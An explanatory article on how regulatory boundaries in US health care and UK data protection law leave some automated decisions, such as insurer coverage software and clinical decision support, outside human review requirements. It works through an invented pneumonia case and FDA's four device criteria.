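# How Regulatory Boundaries Leave Automated Decisions Outside Human Review Requirements

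## What human review requirements are and where they stop

A human review requirement is a legal rule that a person must examine, make or be able to overturn a decision that software produces or shapes. Lawmakers have written such rules for health insurance, medical software, data protection and hiring, among other fields. Each rule applies only to certain products, organisations, kinds of decision or degrees of automation. A decision outside those limits can go ahead without the review, however much it matters to the person it affects.

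Two programs might affect the care of a patient in the United States with a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. At the clinic, one program reads the diagnosis, the patient's age and other illnesses, and drafts a treatment plan with a possible medication for the doctor to revise and approve. The doctor then asks the patient's insurer for prior authorization, which is the insurer's decision, before the patient receives care, on whether to cover it. At the insurer, a second program compares the request and the medical record with the insurance plan's coverage rules and recommends whether to pay.

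Both programs may use the same electronic health record, and both affect whether the patient gets the drug, but different laws govern them. The clinic's program is clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medical devices, uses a nearly identical program as an example in its guidance of January 29, 2026. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of that document by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a program if it meets the remaining legal conditions, including that the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation. That condition does not apply to the insurer's program, which advises on payment. Whoever regulates the patient's health plan sets the rules for that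 program.

Programs like the insurer's are common. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37 per cent reported using AI for prior authorization and 44 per cent for deciding claims. The distinction between advising on care and advising on payment has also begun to blur. *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press article, describes insurers using AI to flag patients and recommend care as well as to pre-approve treatment. A program that does all of this is hard to classify as either.

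### American agencies and health plans

The FDA regulates products. It first asks whether software meets the legal definition of a medical device. If not, it is non-device software, and the agency's device rules do not apply. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It also oversees Medicaid, which the states and the federal government jointly fund for people on low incomes. State insurance regulators supervise the insurers that do business in their state. The Department of Labor enforces the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on benefits that private employers provide.

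CMS both regulates AI and uses it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that the federal government is testing AI for certain prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare, through contracts with technology companies in six states. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

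Which of these bodies governs a coverage decision depends on the patient's plan.

| Type of plan | Who pays the claims | Who mainly regulates coverage decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government | CMS |
| Medicare Advantage | A private insurer under contract with Medicare | CMS |
| Medicaid | State and federal governments, often through a managed care company | The state Medicaid agency and CMS |
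| Individual insurance, including plans from the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces | The insurer | State insurance regulators, above a federal minimum |
| Fully insured employer plan | The insurer from which the employer buys coverage | State insurance regulators and the Department of Labor |
| Self-funded employer plan | The employer, from its own money | The Department of Labor |

Most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-funded plans, and ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance law. An employer that funds its own plan often hires an insurer only to administer it. Two people can therefore carry cards from the same insurer, and have the same program assess their claims, while a state's human review requirement protects only one of them.

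### A duty, a condition and a right

The most direct kind of requirement obliges a qualified person to make a decision or to review it before it takes effect. Under a Medicare Advantage rule reproduced by FindLaw, if a plan expects to refuse care, wholly or partly, as not medically necessary, a physician or another licensed professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan issues its decision. The rule applies to every such refusal, whether or not the patient complains, but not to approvals, which software may issue alone. Some states have stricter rules on who decides. In Illinois, KFF notes, only a "clinical peer" may make an adverse determination (a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage) on grounds of medical necessity, and an automated process may not be the sole basis for it.

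Another kind of rule makes human review a condition of exemption from regulation. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical software from the statutory definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let a health care professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. A maker whose software does not meet this condition remains subject to FDA device regulation.

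The wording does not require anyone to carry out the review. It concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so a hurried doctor who accepts every suggestion does not, merely by doing so, break an FDA rule or turn the program into a device. The protection works only to the extent that doctors actually check the software's reasoning.

Elsewhere the law lets software decide alone but gives the affected person a right to have someone reconsider the result. The United Kingdom has moved towards this model. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect in which no person had meaningful involvement. People subject to these decisions can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft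 Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's summary of the legal change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

In American health coverage, the nearest equivalent is the right to appeal. Under the Affordable Care Act, people with private coverage can appeal a refusal within the plan and then ask an independent body to review it. Such rights help only when somebody uses them. Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they struggle to understand denial letters. In one study of Medicare Advantage, plans overturned nearly 82 per cent of appealed denials. People presumably appeal their stronger cases, so this figure doesn't show how many denials are wrong overall, but it does suggest that some wrong denials stand because nobody challenged them.

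### Being present and being able to change the outcome

All three kinds of rule can include a person in the process without giving them much influence over it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two positions the person can occupy. The person is a "gate" if the software cannot produce a decision until they contribute something, such as an approval. The person is a "switch" if the software produces decisions by default and they can step in to stop or change one, as when a program gives an employee thirty seconds to object before it acts. The two may look alike on a screen, but if the employee doesn't respond, the decision goes through only when they are a switch.

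Requiring a person to approve every case (a gate) is not necessarily safer than giving a person the power to intervene (a switch). Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking adds no judgment, even though the process requires their approval. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure either arrangement, but it seems sound as far as it goes.

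Mello and colleagues warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop" in insurance. The law often requires a medical professional to review each denial, but AI may have assembled the evidence and written the summary that the professional reads, so the reviewer starts with an idea of the right answer. Some insurers may also press reviewers to follow the software's recommendation. Mello and colleagues present these as concerns and add that there is little concrete evidence on how insurers use the tools, so nobody yet knows how often human review is only a formality.

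California's privacy regulations treat a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. British practice distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention", as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. Human involvement is a person's part in making the decision, and it helps determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Human intervention is the safeguard that follows a solely automated decision, and it requires a reviewer with the authority, competence and discretion to alter the result.

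Even a good definition of human review has to be enforced. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* raises the concern that a company will claim human control when one employee signs off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. An employee who does not analyse the cases would fail California's test on a plain reading, but a regulator would have to examine how that employee spends the day to establish this.

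### Four kinds of boundary

A carve-out is a limit in a law's scope, or an exemption from the law, that leaves some products, organisations or decisions outside its duties. Carve-outs in this field follow four kinds of boundary, and the health care examples above include one of each.

- What the product is: if the program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment also analyses brain scans, the FDA treats it as a device and keeps it under oversight.
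- Who uses it: a state law on coverage software binds an insurer's own plans, but probably not a self-funded employer plan that uses the same software.
- What kind of decision it is: most state laws on AI in coverage concern judgments of medical necessity, and may not extend to a refusal on the ground that the plan excludes the service altogether.
- How automated it is: the British rules on automated decisions apply only where no person had meaningful involvement.

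A human review rule applies only to decisions that fall inside every boundary it sets, and those boundaries can be hard to locate. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* quotes the statutory exclusion for software that gives administrative support to "a health care facility", including software that determines eligibility for health benefits. A hospital's billing program fits those words, but it is much less clear whether an insurer counts as a health care facility. A program that advises only on payment probably lies outside the device definition anyway, since that definition depends on the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. Still, the example shows how one phrase can mix the identity of the user with the nature of the product.

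An organisation can take itself outside rules that depend on the degree of automation by changing its own staffing. The National Law Review explains that under the Californian rules, a business that gives trained reviewers real authority over the output is no longer subject to the provisions on automated decision technology or their compliance duties. That is a good result if the reviewers do the work, but if they do not, the public loses both the review and the duties that would otherwise have applied.

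### Deliberate limits and overlapping rules

Many boundaries are deliberate choices by legislators rather than mistakes. The Cures Act removed five categories of software from device regulation because they posed little risk to patients, according to Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. The categories included appointment software and exercise-tracking apps, and FDA scrutiny of an appointment calendar seems unlikely to benefit patients. Clinical decision support is a harder case, and Congress attached more conditions to it. Even there, some critics thought the FDA regulated too much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the complaint that the agency's 2022 guidance held back useful tools by imposing conditions without a clear basis in the statute.

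The dispute continues over newer software. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also insists that software outside the statutory definition should not be treated as a device. The Chamber, as a business lobby, has an interest in keeping the definition narrow, but it is right that an agency cannot extend its own powers merely because a product looks risky.

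There is also a reasonable case for rules that cover denials but not approvals. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests. Mello and colleagues point out that using software to approve the clear cases spares patients a delay and frees medical reviewers for the difficult ones. Requiring a doctor's signature on every approval would slow care down with little benefit to the patients who wait.

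Software that falls outside one rule may still be covered by another. The FDA may never review a Medicare Advantage plan's coverage software, but CMS still governs the coverage decision. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI in Medicare Advantage Plans* summarises a CMS memo that allows plans to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but not algorithms that decide from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes. Every state also prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and KFF suggests that these laws might, depending on their terms, apply to harm from AI in claims review.

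Coverage algorithms are almost unregulated as products, but federal rules cover some of the decisions made with them. A Medicare Advantage plan, for example, breaks a federal rule if it lets an algorithm deny care without a professional's review. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who proposes that states test these programs before vendors may sell them, much as the FDA does with high-risk devices. Monahan describes the algorithms as subject to "essentially no regulatory oversight", which is close to the truth for the software but too strong for the decisions. The description is most accurate for self-funded employer plans, where ERISA still requires a "full and fair" review of every claim but the Department of Labor has yet to interpret what those words mean when software does the reviewing.

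## Mapping a decision before asking which rule applies

Each rule has a limited scope, so two outputs of the same program may fall under different rules. An analyst therefore does better to split the process at a hospital or an insurer into separate decisions and ask the same questions about each one. Asking whether the law requires human review of "the AI" as a whole is seldom useful.

An output counts as a separate decision if a person or another program acts on it and a different output could have changed the care someone received or the money someone paid. This test includes risk scores and predictions that nobody in the organisation would call decisions, but excludes spelling corrections in a letter.

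### The five questions

1. What is the decision, and whom does it affect?
2. Who operates the software?
3. Which legal definition covers the software or its operator?
4. Which words in the rule trigger human review?
5. What record would show that the review happened?

The decision should be written as a sentence with an actor, an action and a date, such as "on the sixth day, the plan agreed to pay for a nursing facility". A phrase like "AI in utilization review" is too vague to compare with a statute. The date matters because, as KFF explains, insurers review care before, during (concurrent review) and after treatment. Who bears the result also matters, because a rule that protects patients from a refusal of care may do nothing for a hospital that is paid less than it billed.

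The organization that runs a program often did not make it. State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* show that only 8 of the 78 insurers using AI had developed it without outside companies or components. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their electronic health record. The analyst should therefore note who made the program, who runs it and on whose behalf. In a self-funded plan, these may be a software vendor, an insurer acting as administrator, and the employer.

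An organisation's own inventory may be incomplete. According to Rosanes, in *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*, 60 per cent of the health plans in a summer 2026 survey had employees who used unauthorised AI tools.

Some legal definitions describe a product, as the FDA's definition of a device does, and others describe an organisation, such as a state-licensed insurer. The analyst should check both kinds and, if none fits, list the definitions ruled out. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether no rule applies or nobody checked.

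The analyst needs to copy a rule's trigger words exactly, such as the Medicare Advantage rule's reference to medical necessity, and compare each one with the sentence that describes the decision. A paraphrase can make the comparison inaccurate, since "deny" and "reduce" look interchangeable in a summary but may have different legal results.

The last question is what evidence would show that a person reviewed the decision, and it helps to settle this before asking anyone for files. A useful record identifies the reviewer, the time of the review, the material the reviewer saw and any change the reviewer made. General documents about the model are no substitute. Chang and colleagues found that 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, but such tests measure a model's performance across many patients and can't establish whether anyone looked at a particular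 patient's case. One insurer told NAIC about tools that monitor how long staff take over decisions to detect automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions). Those timing logs would be much better evidence than general documents about the model.

### The pneumonia case

An invented case shows how to apply the questions. A 78-year-old woman with private Medicare Advantage coverage is hospitalized with pneumonia, and software produces five outputs that affect her care or its cost.

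Within hours, a program in the hospital's record system calculates from her vital signs and blood tests that she may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse. Another program recommends an antibiotic, which her doctor prescribes. By the sixth day she is recovering but too weak to go home, so the hospital asks her plan for prior authorization for a nursing facility. The plan's software compares her record with the coverage criteria and recommends approval, and the plan agrees. Another program predicts that she will need 14 days there, and the plan sets her coverage to end after that time. Weeks after she leaves, the plan's claims software finds that her record supports a diagnosis of pneumonia but not sepsis, which the hospital also billed for. The plan reduces the hospital's payment, a practice known as downcoding.

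In the variant, a 60-year-old man is in the same hospital with the same illness, and the software produces the same five outputs. He works for a private company that has hired the woman's insurer to administer its self-funded plan.

KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), based on interviews with 1,937 private and non-federal public employers, puts 71 per cent of covered workers in self-funded plans. The share is 85 per cent at firms with 200 or more workers and 25 per cent at smaller ones. However, 38 per cent of covered workers at the smaller firms have a "level-funded" plan, which combines a small self-funded component with insurance that takes on much of the employer's risk. Employer size is therefore an unreliable guide to how a plan is funded, and the analyst has to check the plan's own documents.

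The map below leaves the two legal columns open, since filling them takes a close reading of each rule.

| Output | Decision and who is affected | Operator of the software | Legal definition | Words that trigger review | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Whether staff check the patient urgently; affects the patient | The hospital | Open | Open | Alert log, with the staff's response |
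| Treatment recommendation | Which antibiotic the doctor considers; affects the patient | The hospital | Open | Open | The recommendation, its stated basis and the doctor's order |
| Prior authorization | Whether the plan will pay for a nursing facility; affects the patient and the facility | Woman: the Medicare Advantage insurer. Man: the same insurer, for his employer | Open | Open | The reviewer's name, qualifications and notes, and the file as the reviewer saw it |
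| Predicted length of stay | The last day the plan will pay for; affects the patient and the facility | As for prior authorization | Open | Open | The prediction, the end date and any fresh assessment of the patient |
| Reduced payment | How much the hospital receives; affects the hospital and possibly the patient's share of the bill | As for prior authorization | Open | Open | Original and revised billing codes, the reason for the change and who approved it |

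Two of these rows would change if the software produced the opposite result. If it had recommended refusing the nursing facility, the prior authorization row would need a separate legal answer, because many review rules cover denials but not approvals. If the sepsis score had stayed below the alert threshold, the nurse would have received no alert to review, even though the patient might have been in greater danger.

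### Common mapping errors

A vendor's product is a poor unit of analysis because one product can play different roles in different decisions. One insurer told NAIC that it uses AI from a vendor, Cohere, to convert faxes into structured data, pick out clinical details and retrieve relevant passages for the staff who review cases by hand. The AI also estimates, from clinicians' past decisions, the probability that a request meets the test of medical necessity, and approves the request if the probability is high enough. The same product therefore approves some requests with no reviewer and prepares the file for a human reviewer in other cases, and a single entry for "Cohere" would merge these two different decisions. Mello and colleagues found that some newer vendors sell shared tools to both insurers and providers, so one product could appear in both the clinical rows and the coverage rows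 of the same map.

An analyst can also easily miss an earlier score that fixes the outcome. Suppose the woman receives a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that her coverage will end on day 14. A map that begins with the letter shows a human decision, although the date came from a prediction at the start of her stay. The analyst needs to know whether the doctor could have chosen another date and had any reason to consider one. To find such scores, the analyst can start from the outcome and work backwards, asking at each step which earlier output would have changed the result if it had been different. This is also more practical than starting from a list of software, since Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools.

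Disputes over who actually made a decision have reached the courts. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators, describes a 2023 federal class action against UnitedHealthcare. The plaintiffs allege that the company wrongly denied care to elderly Medicare Advantage patients by overriding their doctors' judgments of what was medically necessary.

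Some early outputs never lead to a coverage request. PYMNTS reports that the insurer Sun Life uses AI to identify members with cancer and other costly conditions and connect them to suitable clinical trials. A member the program overlooks receives no denial to appeal, so a map that starts from denials will leave that member out.

Other analysts stop at the first regulator they find. They may assume that the FDA has dealt with the coverage software, or that if it hasn't, nobody has. The search has to continue to CMS for the woman and to the Department of Labor for the man. Even the right agency's regulations may not contain every requirement. In Medicaid, KFF notes, states can use their contracts with managed care companies to require disclosure of AI in prior authorization.

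### How common the tools are

Predictive software like that behind the sepsis alert is common in American hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that 71 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. The figure was 86 per cent for hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37 per cent for independent ones. Among the users, about 92 per cent predicted risks for inpatients and about 45 per cent used the software to recommend treatments. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36 to 61 per cent in a year. The data came from a survey that the American Hospital Association offered to every US hospital. In 2024, 51 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between those that replied and those that did not.

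Generative AI was less common at that point. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that, of 2,174 hospitals analysed from the same 2024 survey, 31.5 per cent had it in their health records and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a newer poll, in which a market research firm surveyed executives at 120 health systems and found that 75 per cent of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59 per cent in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the hospital figures because a health system may own many hospitals.

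The NAIC survey is still the best source on insurers. Regulators in 16 states sent it out in October 2024 under their legal powers to examine insurers, with answers due in January 2025. They required responses from companies that operated in one of those states and had more than $250 million in premiums nationwide, and from others with a significant market share. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78 (84 per cent) used AI or machine learning. The definition was broad enough to include some conventional statistical models, so not all of them necessarily used anything like a chatbot.

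The survey has produced several figures for prior authorization. NAIC counted 18 of the 93 insurers, or 19 per cent, with AI already in production for it. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys 2025), the regulators' own summary, gives 29 per cent, which matches 18 of the 62 insurers that had such tools or planned them. Mello and colleagues cite 37 per cent as current use, which matches the 18 plus another 16 of the 93 that expected to have the tools within a year. But elsewhere in the survey, 29 insurers said they had AI in production to review requests for approval in the individual market alone. The insurers evidently read the questions differently. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of them probably had working tools in early 2025.

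Far fewer used AI to deny requests. NAIC's summary states that 12 per cent of companies do so, but the question also covered companies that were planning or exploring it. Of the 76 companies selling individual coverage, 9 answered yes, and only 4 had the software in production. Again counting plans and exploration as well as use, 14 of the 76 reported AI for concurrent review, the stage at which the woman's end date falls, and 18 reported it for downcoding.

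NAIC's questions covered fully insured major medical plans and student plans, not Medicare Advantage or the administration of self-funded plans, so neither patient in the pneumonia case belongs to the population it studied. But the same companies often sell all of these, and 67 of 84 companies told NAIC that their AI delivery, testing, monitoring and governance did not differ by line of business, state or region. Both patients would therefore probably encounter similar AI tools.

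More recent evidence on insurers is limited. Rosanes reports that 97 per cent of health plans were piloting or using AI in summer 2026, but the survey had 70 respondents, only about 30 of them from health plans, and Rosanes calls the results directional rather than representative. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports a KFF analysis in which insurers' denial rates for 2025 ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, but a rate alone does not show how much of the work software did. KLRD cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 61 per cent of doctors worried that health plans' AI was increasing denials.

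NAIC also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention, and 54 of 84 companies said none did. One respondent called the question badly worded and asked whether to answer "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The objection is fair because the percentages are shares of algorithms, so an insurer could truthfully report that 5 per cent were fully automated even if that 5 per cent approved most of its prior authorization requests.

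## Testing clinical software against the four device criteria

The sepsis alert and the antibiotic recommendation in the pneumonia case both come from software that a hospital uses to guide treatment, so the first question is whether that software is a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists the kinds of software that Congress excluded from the device definition, and paragraph (1)(E) covers clinical decision support. FDA interprets that paragraph in its guidance of January 29, 2026, which Innolitics has transcribed.

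FDA tests each software function (each distinct thing the software does) rather than the whole product, which suits a map that lists outputs separately. When a product has both device and non-device functions, the statute, in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, bars FDA from regulating the non-device functions as a device, though the agency may consider how they affect the device functions.

Paragraph (1)(E) excludes a function from the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

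1. **Inputs.** The maker does not intend the function to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Medical information.** The function displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** The function supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
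4. **Independent review.** The function enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

A software function that fails one of the four criteria is a device only if it also meets the general definition of a device. Software that advises on a particular patient's treatment normally meets that definition.

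### Which data a program may use

Under the inputs and medical information criteria, the same fact about a patient can count as either a signal or medical information, depending on how far it has already been processed. A potassium level in the patient's record is medical information, but the electrical response from which a laboratory instrument calculates that level is a signal, and software that analyses it is a device. Software may use a clinician's note that a heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation, but software that reads the tracing itself fails the inputs criterion.

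The frequency of measurement also matters. FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements", and adds that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form one. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration is analysing a pattern. FDA lists software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several intravenous fluids as a non-device example. FDA acknowledges that measurement ranges from single to continuous but gives no cut-off, so the maker of a program that reads vital signs every four hours has to argue by comparison with the examples.

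The relevance of medical information to care must be supported by what FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines, but clinicians need not commonly discuss the information.

### One recommendation or several

The recommendations criterion requires the user to be a health care professional, which FDA defines as anyone with a state licence, registration or certification to administer care. Nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers qualify. The software may list options and may rank them. It fails the criterion if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, or if the maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment.

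A strict rule against single answers would cause problems when only one option is clinically appropriate, because a maker could pass by adding poor alternatives to the list. In such cases, if the function meets all the other criteria, FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the Act's requirements. The function still fails the recommendations criterion and remains legally a device.

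Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who advise device companies, write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it is unclear why FDA did not widen its reading of the criterion instead. They point out that developers get the same result either way, but that FDA can later withdraw its discretion.

An auditor should record whether software is a non-device under section 520(o) or is only covered by enforcement discretion, because a compliance file that marks both as "exempt" does not show which could become regulated at short notice. To bring non-device decision support back under regulation through section 520(o), the government must find that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order with its evidence, and allow at least 30 days for comment. Enforcement discretion for single recommendations has no such protection. FDA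 introduced it in a non-binding document and, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, without first seeking public comment.

FDA gives no procedure for establishing that only one option is appropriate, so in practice the software's maker judges this first. The agency's examples suggest a relaxed approach. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several suitable antibiotics, so either FDA has an unusually clear-cut infection in mind or it does not apply the condition strictly.

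### FDA's paired examples

FDA illustrates its discretion with pairs of nearly identical functions. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against the functions in the left column, but it continues to regulate the versions in the middle column.

| Enforcement discretion | Regulated device | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | The same score for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
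| The same cardiovascular score | The score with added genetic data of no established relevance | Data |
| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | Pathways for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency | Urgency |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Urgency and data |
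| A specific antibiotic, from symptoms and history | The same function, with analysis of spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infection | Data |
| A draft summary and diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | The same function, with analysis of the image itself | Data |

In the cardiovascular pair, the patient's details and the doctor may be identical, but a high risk over the next 24 hours calls for immediate action. FDA assumes that the doctor is then unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning.

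Gonzalez and Newberger observe that FDA does not state what prediction period would qualify for discretion. The examples include 24 hours on one side and 90 days on the other, so a program that predicts 30-day readmission falls between them. How soon the clinician has to act probably matters more. A doctor who sees a 30-day score while planning a routine appointment has time to examine it, but one who sees it as the patient is leaving the ward may not.

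Sepsis alerts are a simpler case. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. Such software fails the recommendations criterion because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output, and the independent review criterion because the alarm supports an urgent decision. Enforcement discretion is unavailable because it covers only functions that meet every criterion except the one on recommendations.

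A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital or health plan covers or prefers. FDA's non-device examples include software that alerts clinicians to formulary changes and recommends alternatives, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Such an alert may move a patient to a different drug because the plan gets a better price for it. The exclusion can still apply, because the four criteria concern the type of data, the form of the advice and the clinician's ability to check it, not whether cost influenced the recommendation.

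### The gap in the independent review criterion

For software to meet the independent review criterion, FDA recommends that its maker state the purpose, intended users and intended patients. The maker should also identify the data the software needs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. With each recommendation, the software should show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Makers may take another approach if it achieves the same result, and some may need to run usability tests.

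Two of FDA's examples illustrate the criterion. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks authorised depression treatments. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The cancer program is non-device software because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and adds warnings from the drug labels. The depression program is a device because it provides none of this.

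A doctor could accept the cancer program's top suggestion every time without opening a single study, and the program would still be non-device software, because the criterion concerns only what the maker intends. The evidence of that intent is labels, screens and design documents, which can show that a review was possible but not that one took place.

FDA also assumes working conditions that the software maker does not control. In its examples of software that meets the criterion, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying guidelines or studies. A hospital could buy such software and then schedule its doctors so tightly that none of them could read the studies. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not regulate clinical practice, so it does not cover the doctors' schedule.

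FDA's guidance includes a passage on automation bias, which covers both following incorrect advice from software and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, FDA moved this passage in January 2026 from its discussion of recommendations to its discussion of independent review. The agency now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a professional could review the basis for a recommendation. But it uses automation bias only to classify software. Once FDA has accepted a function as non-device, the guidance provides no way to find out whether users have stopped checking its recommendations.

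### What device status would add

If a function is a device, its manufacturer must meet FDA requirements. Many devices need FDA clearance or approval before they go on sale, though some types are exempt from premarket review. Manufacturers must also comply with rules on manufacturing, labelling, surveillance, device tracking and the reporting of adverse events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016).

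These duties could matter to patients. Before a sepsis alert reached a hospital, FDA could examine how many cases it missed, and the manufacturer would later have to report certain harms. Makers of non-device software have no such duties. If an antibiotic program repeatedly recommended the wrong drug, doctors might complain to the maker, but device law would not require the maker to tell FDA.

Device status would not, however, create a general duty for a clinician to review each case. The duties described above fall on the manufacturer and concern the product's performance across many patients. A nurse who silences a sepsis alarm without looking at the patient may breach hospital policy or professional standards, but the alarm's device status does not by itself require anyone to check the patient.

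For device and non-device software alike, then, a hospital that wants clinicians to review each case has to require it through its own policies.

### The two clinical rows of the pneumonia case

The sepsis program uses vital signs and blood tests. It may satisfy the inputs criterion if it uses occasional readings, but hourly readings would probably count as a pattern and fail it. Either way, the program is a device that FDA regulates, because it detects a life-threatening condition and alerts a nurse.

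The antibiotic program is harder to classify. If it gave the doctor a list of suitable drugs and the guideline that supports them, it would resemble FDA's example of software that lists treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms, and it would be non-device software. As described, it recommended one antibiotic, so it fails the recommendations criterion and relies on enforcement discretion.

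The woman's possible sepsis complicates this because a doctor who suspects sepsis has to choose an antibiotic quickly. FDA considers that software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent review criterion. A program that the maker intends for choosing antibiotics in suspected sepsis would be a regulated device. A program intended for ordinary pneumonia would probably keep its non-device status even if a doctor used it in an emergency, because the criteria depend on intended use. The analyst needs the maker's statement of intended use as well as the patient's record.

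| Output | Criteria it fails | Legal definition | Words that trigger human review | Record to request from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Recommendations and independent review; possibly inputs and medical information | Device | None in the four criteria | FDA authorisation and the use it covers |
| Antibiotic recommendation, one drug | Recommendations | Device under enforcement discretion | None; the maker must intend to enable review | Intended use, and the reason only one option is appropriate |
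| Antibiotic recommendation, list of drugs | None | Non-device | None; the maker must intend to enable review | Intended use, and the information that doctors receive about the basis |

These results are the same for the 60-year-old man, because FDA's test does not depend on who pays for the treatment.

### General-purpose chatbots

FDA's criteria work best for software with a fixed task. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, may explain pneumonia in general terms in one reply and produce a treatment plan for a particular patient in the next.

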